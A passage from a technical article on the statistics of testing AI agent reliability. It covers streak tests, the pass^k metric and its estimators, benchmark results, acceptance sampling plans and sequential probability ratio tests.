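F(m) = F(m − 1) + (1 − p)pᵏ[1 − F(m − k − 1)]

The added term is the probability that the streak ends at attempt m. This requires the last k attempts to succeed, the one before them to fail, and no streak to have occurred earlier. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) works through small cases that make this easy to check. With k = 2, a streak can end at attempt 4 in only two ways: two failures and then two successes, or a success, a failure and two successes. Their probabilities add up to (1 − p)p², which matches the recursion. *Type II success runs of Bernoulli trials separated by a gap* (2025) gives another recursion for the same quantity,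 splitting the cases by the number of successes before the first failure.

For a streak of ten, the cap makes a large difference:

| Maximum attempts | A pass shows that p is above (95% confidence) | Agent at p = 50% passes | Agent at p = 80% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 50 | 55% | 2.0% | 72% |
| 100 | 51% | 4.4% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 39% | over 99.9% |

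The row for ten attempts is the zero-failure test. Allowing fifty attempts lowers the certified rate from 74% to 55%, although the streak is ten successes in both cases. A report of "ten in a row" should therefore include the total number of attempts.

The looser rule helps good agents. An agent with p = 95% passes the ten-attempt zero-failure test 60% of the time, and gets a streak of ten within fifty attempts 99.9% of the time. But a plan that allows up to five failures in the same fifty attempts would better distinguish the 95% agent from the 80% agent. The 80% agent would pass less than 5% of the time, compared with 72% under the streak rule.

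A tester who still prefers a streak can require a longer one to offset the extra chances to achieve it. Certifying a 90% success rate takes 29 successes in a row if the streak must start with the first attempt, and 47 in a row if it may fall anywhere in 100 attempts. An agent with a 99% success rate passes the 100-attempt test 93% of the time and the 29-attempt test 75% of the time.

### Start-up demonstration tests

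Reliability engineers have studied streak rules for decades as start-up demonstration tests, which check whether equipment such as a generator, lawn mower or fire alarm starts dependably. *Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013) traces the history of these tests to Hahn and Gage, who in 1983 analyzed a test that accepts a unit after a set number of successful starts in a row and ignores all failures. Viveros and Balakrishnan later derived the average length of such a test and extended the analysis to starts that affect one another.

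A later version limits the number of failures. In Balakrishnan and Chan, in *Start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units upon observing d failures*, the unit must complete its streak before the dth failure. Each failure ends one try at the streak, so the unit gets d tries and passes with probability

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵈ

Setting the failure limit d to 1 gives a zero-failure test, and removing the limit gives the test that Hahn and Gage analyzed. Smith and Griffith provide procedures for choosing the streak length and the failure limit together. For example, 39 successes in a row before the third failure certify a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. An agent with a 99% success rate passes this test 97% of the time, using 46 attempts on average and never more than 117. The 29-attempt zero-failure test certifies the same rate, but that agent fails it a quarter of the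 time.

An agent's chance of passing depends on how the rule counts failures. Some variants reject a unit only after several failures in a row. An agent that succeeds on 80% of trials has a 79% chance of getting ten straight successes before three straight failures, but only a 29% chance of getting them before three failures of any kind. A two-stage design by Balakrishnan and Chan gives the unit a second chance after a set number of failures, but requires a different streak.

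Engineers often repair a unit after a failure and continue the test. Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, in *Some extended testing procedures and optimal design of tests*, discuss procedures with a corrective action after the first failure, meant to raise the success rate. If pᵢ is the success rate during the ith try, the formula becomes

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p₁ᵏ)(1 − p₂ᵏ) … (1 − p_dᵏ)

Suppose an agent with p = 80% fails, and its developer then changes the prompt. With k = 10, the next attempt passes 60% of the time if the change raised p to 95%, and 11% of the time if it had no effect. A pass is then some evidence that the change worked, but only attempts made since the change are evidence about the new version.

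Failures can also make an agent worse, for instance by leaving behind damaged files. *Longest run for q-binary trials* (Oh and Sapargali, 2026) analyzes sequences of trials in which the success rate falls by a constant factor after each failure. In that case an agent may never pass, even with unlimited attempts. If an agent starts with a 95% success rate and each failure multiplies that rate by 0.95, it has about a 14% chance of never getting ten successes in a row.

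Developers who fix an agent after each failure and restart the test are in effect using a streak rule. If none of the fixes works and the agent still succeeds at the unacceptable rate of 95%, it has a 5% chance of passing the 59-attempt test on each try and a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. To keep the false-pass risk across ten tries at 5%, the developer would have to require 103 successes in a row on each try.

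The robot exam allowed no retakes, but Bai and colleagues had the coding agent start over on the same task several times. For stacking two bowls, one of three programs passed. The other two aborted on roughly 3% of layouts in the re-run. If all three programs had that abort rate, at least one would pass the abort rule 14% of the time.

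## pass^k: every one of k attempts must succeed

An agent with success rate p passes a zero-failure test of k attempts with probability pᵏ. Many agent benchmarks now report this probability as a score, called pass^k ("pass hat k"). For a single task, pass^k is simply pᵏ, the probability that all of k independent attempts succeed. For a benchmark of M tasks with success rates p₁ to p_M, it is the average over the tasks:

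pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M

At k = 1, pass^k equals pass@k. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the metric for customer service, where an agent normally gets only one try with each customer. The benchmark puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle, and then compares the shop's database with the correct result. The best model at the time, gpt-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

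Even that was much higher than the 2% pass^8 gpt-4o would have scored if it had succeeded at its average rate of 61% on every task. It must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Estimating pass^k from n attempts

Suppose that an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over tasks. The fraction is the share of all sets of k recorded attempts in which every attempt succeeded, and it is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator. It needs at least k attempts per task.

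The obvious alternative, (c/n)ᵏ, overestimates pass^k on average. With two attempts and p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.25, but the alternative gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.375. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call this the plug-in estimator and explain the bias in two ways. The estimator in effect draws k attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. And because the curve xᵏ bends upward, overestimating p raises the result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The bias can be large when k is close to n. For a task with p = 0.9 and twenty attempts, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the plug-in estimate averages 26%.

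Another weakness of the unbiased estimator is that it can take only a few, widely spaced values when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulated settings, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20% and two more to 100%, while one fewer would have lowered it to zero. An agent whose true success rate is 80% has a pass^8 of 17%. In ten attempts, its estimate would be 0 about 32% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time and 100% the remaining 11%. These estimates average 17%, but a single test gives little information about which agent produced the result.

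The exact interval for p gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Because pᵏ rises with p, a tester can raise both ends of that interval to the kth power to get an interval for pass^k. For 8 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval for p is 44% to 97%, so the interval for pass^8 is 0.2% to 82%.

### The estimated error after a perfect record

Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for one task:

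Var = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r = 1 to k

The expression in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Together, two such sets contain 2k − r different attempts, which all succeed with probability p²ᵏ⁻ʳ. The more attempts the sets share, the more their results agree, so each set adds less information. For p = 0.8 and k = 8, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 30 percentage points with ten attempts and 7 with a hundred.

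The formula requires the true p, which the tester doesn't know. Testers usually substitute c/n, which fails at both extremes, just as the bell-curve interval does. If all n attempts succeed, every term in the sum is zero, and the tester reports a pass^k of 100% with no error. If no attempts succeed, the tester reports 0%, also with no error.

For pass^k, the estimation error is more serious after a perfect record than after a record of only failures. With one-sided 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts still allow a success rate p of up to 26%, but an agent with that rate would succeed eight times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries, so an estimate of zero for pass^8 is close enough. Ten successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 100% for pass^8, but they show only that p is above 74%, so the lower bound on pass^8 is 0.74 to the eighth power, or 9%.

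The lower bound on p after n successes in n attempts is 0.05 to the power 1/n, so the lower bound on pass^k is 0.05 to the power k/n. When k equals n, the bound on pass^k is always 5%. For example, the bound on p rises from 55% after five successes in five attempts to 86% after twenty in twenty, but the bounds on pass^5 and pass^20 are both 5%. To show that pass^k on a task is at least 90%, a tester needs about 28 times k attempts without a failure, or 228 for pass^8.

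### The inversion error

Taking the kth root of pass^k gives the success rate per attempt on a single task, but on a whole benchmark it can give a rate that is far too high. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. Its pass^8 is about 50%, because the harder tasks contribute almost nothing. The eighth root of 50% is 92%, but the agent's average success rate is 75%.

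The root never understates the average. Let m be the average of the success rates. The curve xᵏ lies on or above its tangent at m, so for every task

pᵢᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k·mᵏ⁻¹(pᵢ − m)

Averaging over the tasks makes the last term vanish, so pass^k ≥ mᵏ, and therefore the kth root of pass^k is at least m.

The two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same inequality to repeated runs that share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template or cache state. If the condition changes the success rate, pass^k exceeds the value calculated from the average rate, even on a single task.

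The average success rate is also at least as high as pass^k, because pᵏ can't be larger than p. A pass^8 of 50% is therefore compatible with any average from 50% to 92%. The average is 50% if the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, and 92% if all tasks are equally hard. Because a pass^8 of 50% doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate on any particular task, a developer who requires at least that score before release could approve an agent that always fails on half its tasks.

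The choice of k can also change which of two agents scores higher. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores higher than the agent in the example above at k = 1 (80% to 75%) and k = 2 (64% to 62.5%), but lower at k = 3 (51% to 56%).

### Thinkingbox: twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the larger sets of repeated attempts. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through software tools. An attempt succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 30 tasks also have requirements for the agent's last message. The testers ran each of 18 models twenty times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model, and reset the database before each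 attempt.

These are the results for seven of the models, in order of pass@1:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, as published | Tasks with 20 of 20 | Tasks with 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 |
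| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

When k equals n, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks with a perfect record, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also notes. Li and colleagues say they published the plug-in estimate instead, because the unbiased estimator gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between weak models. The plug-in gives a task with 19 successes out of 20 a score of 36%, which explains why GPT-5.4's published figure is five points above its share of perfect tasks. Claude Opus 5's published figure matches its share of perfect tasks to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely under the plug-in. Because that figure probably came from the unbiased formula, it is safer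 to compare the models by their perfect-record counts.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 succeed about equally often on a single attempt, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It completed 231 tasks on every attempt and 147 on none, so its results varied on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 rank fifth and sixth of the 18 models on pass@1. On pass^20 GPT-6 Astra is second and Kimi K3 sixth, while on pass@20 Kimi K3 is first and GPT-6 Astra eleventh. A company could learn which tasks GPT-6 Astra fails and give those to someone else. With Kimi K3, it would have to check the result of nearly every task, but a second try would often help.

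Estimating a model's average success rate by taking the twentieth root of its pass^20 score (the inversion error) would give a figure that is far too high. For Claude Opus 5, the twentieth root of 47.5% is 96%, but the actual average is 66.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, the root is also 96%, but the actual average is 58.3%.

A perfect record on a task is still weak evidence that an agent will always succeed at it. An agent with a 95% success rate succeeds on all twenty attempts 36% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra would probably fail some of its 231 perfect tasks occasionally. The results also depend on the set-up. Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the simulated user's wording varied between attempts, so the scores partly reflect the agents' sensitivity to wording.

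Comparing pass@k with pass^k can also show how training improved a model. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant change in the model's pass@5 or pass@20, but its estimated pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

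### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses pass^k on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The models answer in one turn without tools, so this is a test of the model alone. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

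The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% on the main score, "family pass^4", which requires sixteen correct answers, four to each of the four versions of a question.

Most of that drop comes from requiring correct answers to all four versions of a question. For the same five models, pass@1 averages 96.9% and pass^4 on a single question averages 95.5%, so requiring four correct answers to the same question lowers the average by little more than one percentage point. Requiring all four versions lowers it by about another ten. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was almost perfectly consistent, with a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5%. It failed a few questions nearly every time, and one such question is enough to fail the whole family. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4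 to questions that a model always got wrong and half to questions that it sometimes got wrong. The 86% therefore reflects both kinds of failure and is not the chance that a model answers a given question correctly every time.

Six attempts also give only a rough estimate of a question's pass^4. A question scores 7% with four correct answers, 33% with five, and 100% with six, but even with six the lower bound on its pass^4 is only 14%. The average over 136 families is much more precise than any one family's score, but GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 of 92.4% still has a margin of ±4.3 points.

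The family score magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and these refusals alone lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

The score can also show improvements when pass@k is already near its maximum. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, its chance of at least one correct answer in a family stayed near 100%, but its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so the failure rates would probably be lower on a fair sample of easy questions.

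### When pass^k answers the question

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and proposes twelve metrics covering them. The public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* applies these metrics to agents. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development while accuracy rose steadily, and that every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k.

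The gap between pass@k and pass^k measures how much an agent's results vary, not how good they are, so a small gap is a good sign only if pass^k is high. On Thinkingbox, MiniMax-M2.5 had a gap of less than one point between pass@20 and pass^20 because it failed all twenty attempts at 504 of the 507 tasks.

Princeton also distinguishes between agents whose work a person reviews and agents that act alone. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten may still be useful, but the same failure rate is unacceptable in an agent that manages a database unsupervised. For agents that act alone, pass^k can be a practical measure if k is the number of uses that must all succeed. If an agent runs the same payroll check every night and succeeds 99% of the time, its pass^30 is 74%, so about one month in four will include a failure. At 95%, only about one month in five would have no failures.

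The k uses must also be repetitions of the same task. Pass^8 would describe *AgentWorld*'s eight users in a row only if they all asked for the same thing. If each user instead brings a task picked at random from the benchmark, the chance that all eight succeed is the average success rate to the eighth power. For the agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the others, that chance is 10%, while pass^8 is 50%. Using pass^8 to predict the agent's success on a day of eight mixed requests would therefore overstate the chance fivefold.

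## Fixed test plans that tolerate a set number of failures

Under an acceptance plan (n, c), an agent makes n attempts and passes if it fails at most c of them. Zero-failure tests are the plans with c = 0, and they reject many good agents. A larger c requires more attempts to keep the false-pass risk the same, but it lets more good agents pass.

### From telephone parts to agents

Acceptance sampling began in the telephone industry. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig of Bell Laboratories looked for the cheapest inspection that would still protect a buyer from bad batches, or lots. Bell Laboratories staff later helped develop sampling plans for war material. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), these plans evolved into the US military's standard tables. The International Organization for Standardization later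 adopted them as ISO 2859.

The binomial distribution applies to agent tests because the supply of attempts is not fixed and the probability being certified, p, stays the same from one fresh attempt to the next. In a single finite lot, each item an inspector draws changes the mix of those that remain, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans* (Kiermeier, 2008) also uses the binomial for lots from a continuous, stable production process.

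An agent test can need many more attempts than a finite lot needs items. *Attribute Sampling Plans* designs a test for a lot of 500 items, with a 5% risk of rejecting a lot that is 5% defective and a 20% risk of accepting one that is 8% defective. The test samples 226 items, nearly half the lot. An agent would need roughly 400 attempts for the same rates and risks.

The published tables are also a poor fit for agents because they require a lot size. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* gives the alternative of choosing two points on the operating characteristic curve and solving for n and c.

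### Finding n and c

The two points are the unacceptable failure rate with its false-pass risk and the acceptable failure rate with its false-fail risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, argues that a public authority should announce the highest tolerable failure rate in advance, because engineering alone cannot determine it.

Suppose that the unacceptable rate is 95%, the acceptable rate is 99%, and neither risk may exceed 5%. If q = 1 − p is the failure rate, the agent's probability of passing is

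P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to c

This must be at most 0.05 when q = 0.05 and at least 0.95 when q = 0.01. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* notes that the two conditions have no simple, direct solution, but a short search finds the smallest plan:

1. Set c = 0.
2. Find the smallest n at which an agent at the unacceptable rate passes no more than 5% of the time.
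3. Calculate how often an agent at the acceptable rate passes this plan. If it passes at least 95% of the time, stop.
4. Otherwise, raise c by one and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the smallest n because adding attempts without raising c makes the test harder for good and bad agents alike. The search produces these plans:

| Failures allowed (c) | Attempts (n) | Agent at 98% passes | Agent at 99% passes | Agent at 99.5% passes |
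|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% | 99.8% |

All five plans certify a success rate of 95% with 95% confidence. The search ends at (181, 4), which has a false-pass risk of 4.9% and a false-fail risk of 3.6%. The find.plan function in Kiermeier's free package for the statistics language R does this kind of search.

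An agent must succeed in at least 97.8% of its attempts to pass the (181, 4) plan, which certifies only 95%. A common mistake is to use the required rate itself as the pass mark. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building agents from written specifications, recommends ten runs of each ordinary test and a pass mark of 90%. This nine-of-ten rule is a (10, 1) plan, and a pass certifies only 61%. The robot exam by Bai and colleagues required 95 completed tasks in 100 attempts, which is a (100, 5) plan. A program that completes 95% of its tasks passes that part of the exam 62% of the time, and a pass certifies only about 90%.

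For high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data, *TDAD* recommends 50 runs with no failures. Passing certifies a success rate of at least 94%, but an agent that succeeds on 99% of runs will still fail the test about 40% of the time.

An acceptance plan counts all failures equally. If some failures are much worse than others, the tester can apply two plans to the same attempts. Bai and colleagues did this when they allowed five incomplete tasks but no safety aborts.

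For a rule-out claim, c is the number of successes allowed. If an agent completes a dangerous task at most once in 93 attempts, its success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Even a low rate may not be reassuring enough if a single success would be a disaster.

### Choosing how many failures to allow

If the acceptable rate is uncertain, the tester can instead compare the total inspection each plan requires. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, did this for factories that checked every remaining item in a rejected lot. In their example, a lot has 1,000 pieces, normal production is 0.45% defective, and every plan has a 10% risk of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. The plan with the smallest sample tests 75 pieces and allows no defects, but it rejects 29% of normal lots, so the factory inspects an average of 340 pieces per lot. A sample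 of 170 with two defects allowed rejects only 4% of normal lots, which lowers the average to 205. With larger samples, the average rises again.

When an agent fails the test, there are no remaining items to inspect, but a wrongful failure still wastes the developer's time and money. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 99% and the tester stops each test as soon as the verdict is certain. Among the five plans above, the zero-failure test has the lowest expected cost if a wrongful failure costs less than about 190 attempts. If a wrongful failure costs as much as 1,000 attempts, the (181, 4) plan has the lowest expected cost.

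### Why close rates are expensive

With the unacceptable rate fixed at 95% and both risks at 5%, the number of attempts depends on the acceptable rate:

| Acceptable rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 124 |
| 99% | 181 |
| 98% | 386 |
| 97% | roughly 1,000 |
| 96% | roughly 4,600 |

A bell-curve approximation explains the increase. If q₁ is the acceptable failure rate and q₂ the unacceptable one, then

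n ≈ 1.645² · [√(q₁(1 − q₁)) + √(q₂(1 − q₂))]² / (q₂ − q₁)²

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk on each side. The observed failure rate varies by chance around the true one, and this variation shrinks with the square root of n. Halving the gap between the two rates the plan must distinguish therefore takes about four times as many attempts, and somewhat more here because results vary more for an agent at 97% than for one at 99%.

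*Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (Ursini, Poletti and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. Telling a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 2%, with both risks at 5%, takes 7,360 trials, and the lot is rejected if 128 or more of them fail.

The cost also depends on how close the agent itself is to the limit. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, test control programs that learned by trial and error, such as those that steer simulated robots. They certify a program if the exact upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, at 90% confidence, and they calculate how many episodes (attempts) this takes for different numbers of failures:

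| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each program under each test condition. One program, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, failed in 0.81% of them. A program with that failure rate would pass the (105, 2) plan about 95% of the time, so roughly a hundredth of the episodes would probably have been enough. Another program, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of episodes and did not earn a certificate even after 10,000. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1% with an adjustment for testing nine conditions at once, and would have been about 4.9% without it.

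### Stopping once the verdict is certain

A tester often knows the verdict before the last attempt. Under the (181, 4) plan, the agent fails the test at its fifth failure and passes at its 177th success, because at most four attempts can then be failures. Stopping as soon as the verdict is certain is called curtailment. It leaves both risks unchanged, since the full test would have given the same verdict.

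Kundu, in *Curtailed Sampling Plans*, gives a formula for the average length of a curtailed test. In terms of the success rate p, it is

expected attempts = (n − c)/p · P(at most c failures in n + 1 attempts) + (c + 1)/(1 − p) · P(at least c + 2 failures in n + 1 attempts)

For a bad agent, the first probability is almost zero and the second almost one, so the average is close to (c + 1)/(1 − p), the time it takes to accumulate c + 1 failures. With the (181, 4) plan, the averages are:

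| Success rate (p) | Average attempts, out of 181 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 50 |
| 95% | 98 |
| 99% | 177 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from testing bad agents. A good agent still has to make at least 177 attempts, so the tester should allow for the full plan.

Curtailment makes the observed success rate a biased estimate of p. Suppose an agent with p = 0.5 takes a two-attempt zero-failure test, and the tester stops at the first failure. The observed rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5% rather than 50%. A tester who also wants to estimate p from the observed rate should complete all n attempts.

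The saving also depends on running attempts one after another. If the tester starts all 181 at once, an early verdict saves only the unfinished parts of the attempts still running. Starting them in batches of about 20 would still avoid most of the attempts on a bad agent and would take less time than running them one at a time.

### Extending or repeating a failed test

Some methods allow an undecided result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, calculates an approximate 95% interval for the success rate and compares it with a required rate. In its example, an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, and the required rate is 85%. The verdict is "Inconclusive" because the lower end of the interval is about 79%. With 50 attempts, an agent needs at least 48 successes to pass, so the rule for passing is a (50, 2) plan. An agent with a true success rate of 90% passes 11% of the time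 and otherwise almost always gets an inconclusive verdict.

Running more attempts after a failed test, without having planned to, raises the false-pass risk. Suppose a tester runs the 59-attempt zero-failure test and sees one failure. The (93, 1) plan allows one failure, so the tester runs 34 more attempts, sees no more failures and passes the agent. Each plan alone has a false-pass risk of about 5%, but the combined procedure has a risk of 7.5%.

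The additional risk comes from agents that have no failures in the first 59 attempts but would have had two or more in the next 34. The tester passes them after 59 attempts, although they would have failed the (93, 1) plan. An agent at the unacceptable success rate of 95% has a 2.5% chance of passing this way. If the tester is willing to extend the test again to 124 attempts and then to 153, allowing one more failure each time, the false-pass risk reaches 10.6%.

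The table of episodes by GS and colleagues could lead to the same error. They suggest that a tester can add episodes while certification still looks feasible, rather than fix a large budget. A tester who used the first four rows as successive chances to pass would certify a program with a 5% failure rate about 20% of the time, twice the intended 10%. GS and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by fixing the number of episodes at 10,000.

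Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. An agent with a 90% success rate passes a 29-attempt zero-failure test 4.7% of the time, but 13.5% of the time if it gets up to three tries. The start-up demonstration test that requires 39 successes in a row before the third failure keeps this agent's chance of passing at 5%, because the required streak is longer to account for the three tries.

### Two-stage plans

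A tester can extend a test if the pass rule allows for it from the start. The stages then share the allowed 5% false-pass risk. A first stage of 59 attempts uses 4.85 percentage points of that risk, leaving 0.15. After one failure, an agent would have to succeed in another 90 attempts in a row, rather than 34, to keep the total risk at 5%.

A slightly longer first stage works better. With 65 attempts:

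- An agent at 95% has no failures 3.56% of the time and passes immediately.
- It has exactly one failure 12.2% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, no more than 1.44% may pass by this route.
- The second stage must therefore be long enough that 0.122 × 0.95ᵐ is at most 0.0144, where m is its number of attempts. This gives m = 42.

Under the two-stage plan, an agent passes if it has no failures in 65 attempts, or one failure in those 65 and none in the next 42. The false-pass risk is 4.98%. If the tester stops at the second failure, an agent with a 99% success rate passes 74% of the time and uses about 74 attempts on average. Under the same stopping rule, that agent passes the (93, 1) plan 76% of the time and uses 84 attempts on average. The two-stage plan is usually shorter, but it can take up to 107 attempts.

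The tester has to write down the whole rule before the first attempt, including how many extensions are allowed. A tester who decides on a 42-attempt extension only after seeing one failure might also have extended the test after two, and the calculation does not include the chance that an agent passes that way.

Dodge and Romig called this method double sampling and published tables for it. Two-stage plans can also allow more failures. For the largest lots, the US Defense Department's table *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) starts with 52 items. The inspector accepts the lot if none is defective and rejects it if seven or more are. If one to six are defective, the inspector checks 52 more items and accepts the lot if at most six of the 104 are defective. Under this plan, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 9.6% chance of passing, and an agent with a 97% success rate has a 96% chance. The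 97% agent's test ends after the first stage only about a fifth of the time.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* compares one-stage and two-stage plans for a lot of 1,000 items. A one-stage plan that samples 134 items and allows three defects is nearly as likely to accept a 5% defective lot as a two-stage plan with two samples of 88. When 1% of the items are defective, the two-stage plan needs only about 106 items on average.

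Testing in stages can be slow, however. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that double sampling may be impractical when results take a long time, as with food safety tests that take two or three days. An agent's attempts can also take hours, and the second stage can't start until the tester has graded the first. Adding more stages further lowers the average number of attempts but adds more waiting. In a six-stage plan from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, each stage checks 46 items, so testing can end after 46 items or continue to as many as 276.

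## Sequential tests that stop once the evidence is sufficient

Under a fixed plan, a good agent has to make almost every planned attempt, even if the tester stops as soon as the verdict is certain. In a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the tester weighs the evidence after each attempt and stops once it strongly favors either the acceptable or the unacceptable rate. The idea came out of wartime weapons testing, where a Navy captain had complained that an experienced officer could sometimes tell after a few hundred rounds that a long firing trial didn't need to be finished. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, recounts how Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked on a problem that led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Wald published the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

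### The likelihood ratio and its two boundaries

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results at the acceptable rate, divided by their probability at the unacceptable rate. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by

acceptable rate / unacceptable rate

and each failure multiplies it by

(1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − unacceptable rate)

Suppose the unacceptable rate is 90% and the acceptable rate is 98%. A success then multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. On a logarithmic scale, a success adds 0.085 and a failure subtracts 1.609, so about 19 successes offset one failure. The agent passes when the ratio reaches an upper boundary and fails when it reaches a lower one. Until then, the tester keeps running attempts.

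Suppose the upper boundary is 20. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is then at least 20 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the unacceptable rate. Adding the probabilities of these sequences shows that an agent at the acceptable rate is at least 20 times as likely to pass as one at the unacceptable rate. The probability of passing can't exceed 100%, so the false-pass risk is at most 1/20, or 5%. By the same argument, a lower boundary of 1/20 keeps the false-fail risk at or below 5%. The argument holds for sequences of any length, so the tester can check the ratio after every attempt.

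Wald set the boundaries slightly closer together, because a good agent passes a little less than 100% of the time. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* derives the inequalities behind his formulas, which are exact if the ratio always lands precisely on a boundary:

pass boundary = (1 − false-fail risk) / false-pass risk

fail boundary = false-fail risk / (1 − false-pass risk)

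With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

### A test worked by hand

For 90% against 98%, a clean record passes after 35 attempts, because 1.089 to the power 35 is the first power above 19. The tester can work out every other stopping point before the test begins:

| Failures so far | Agent fails if the latest failure came by attempt | Agent passes on reaching attempt |
|---|---|---|
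| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 |
| 5 | 64 | 135 |

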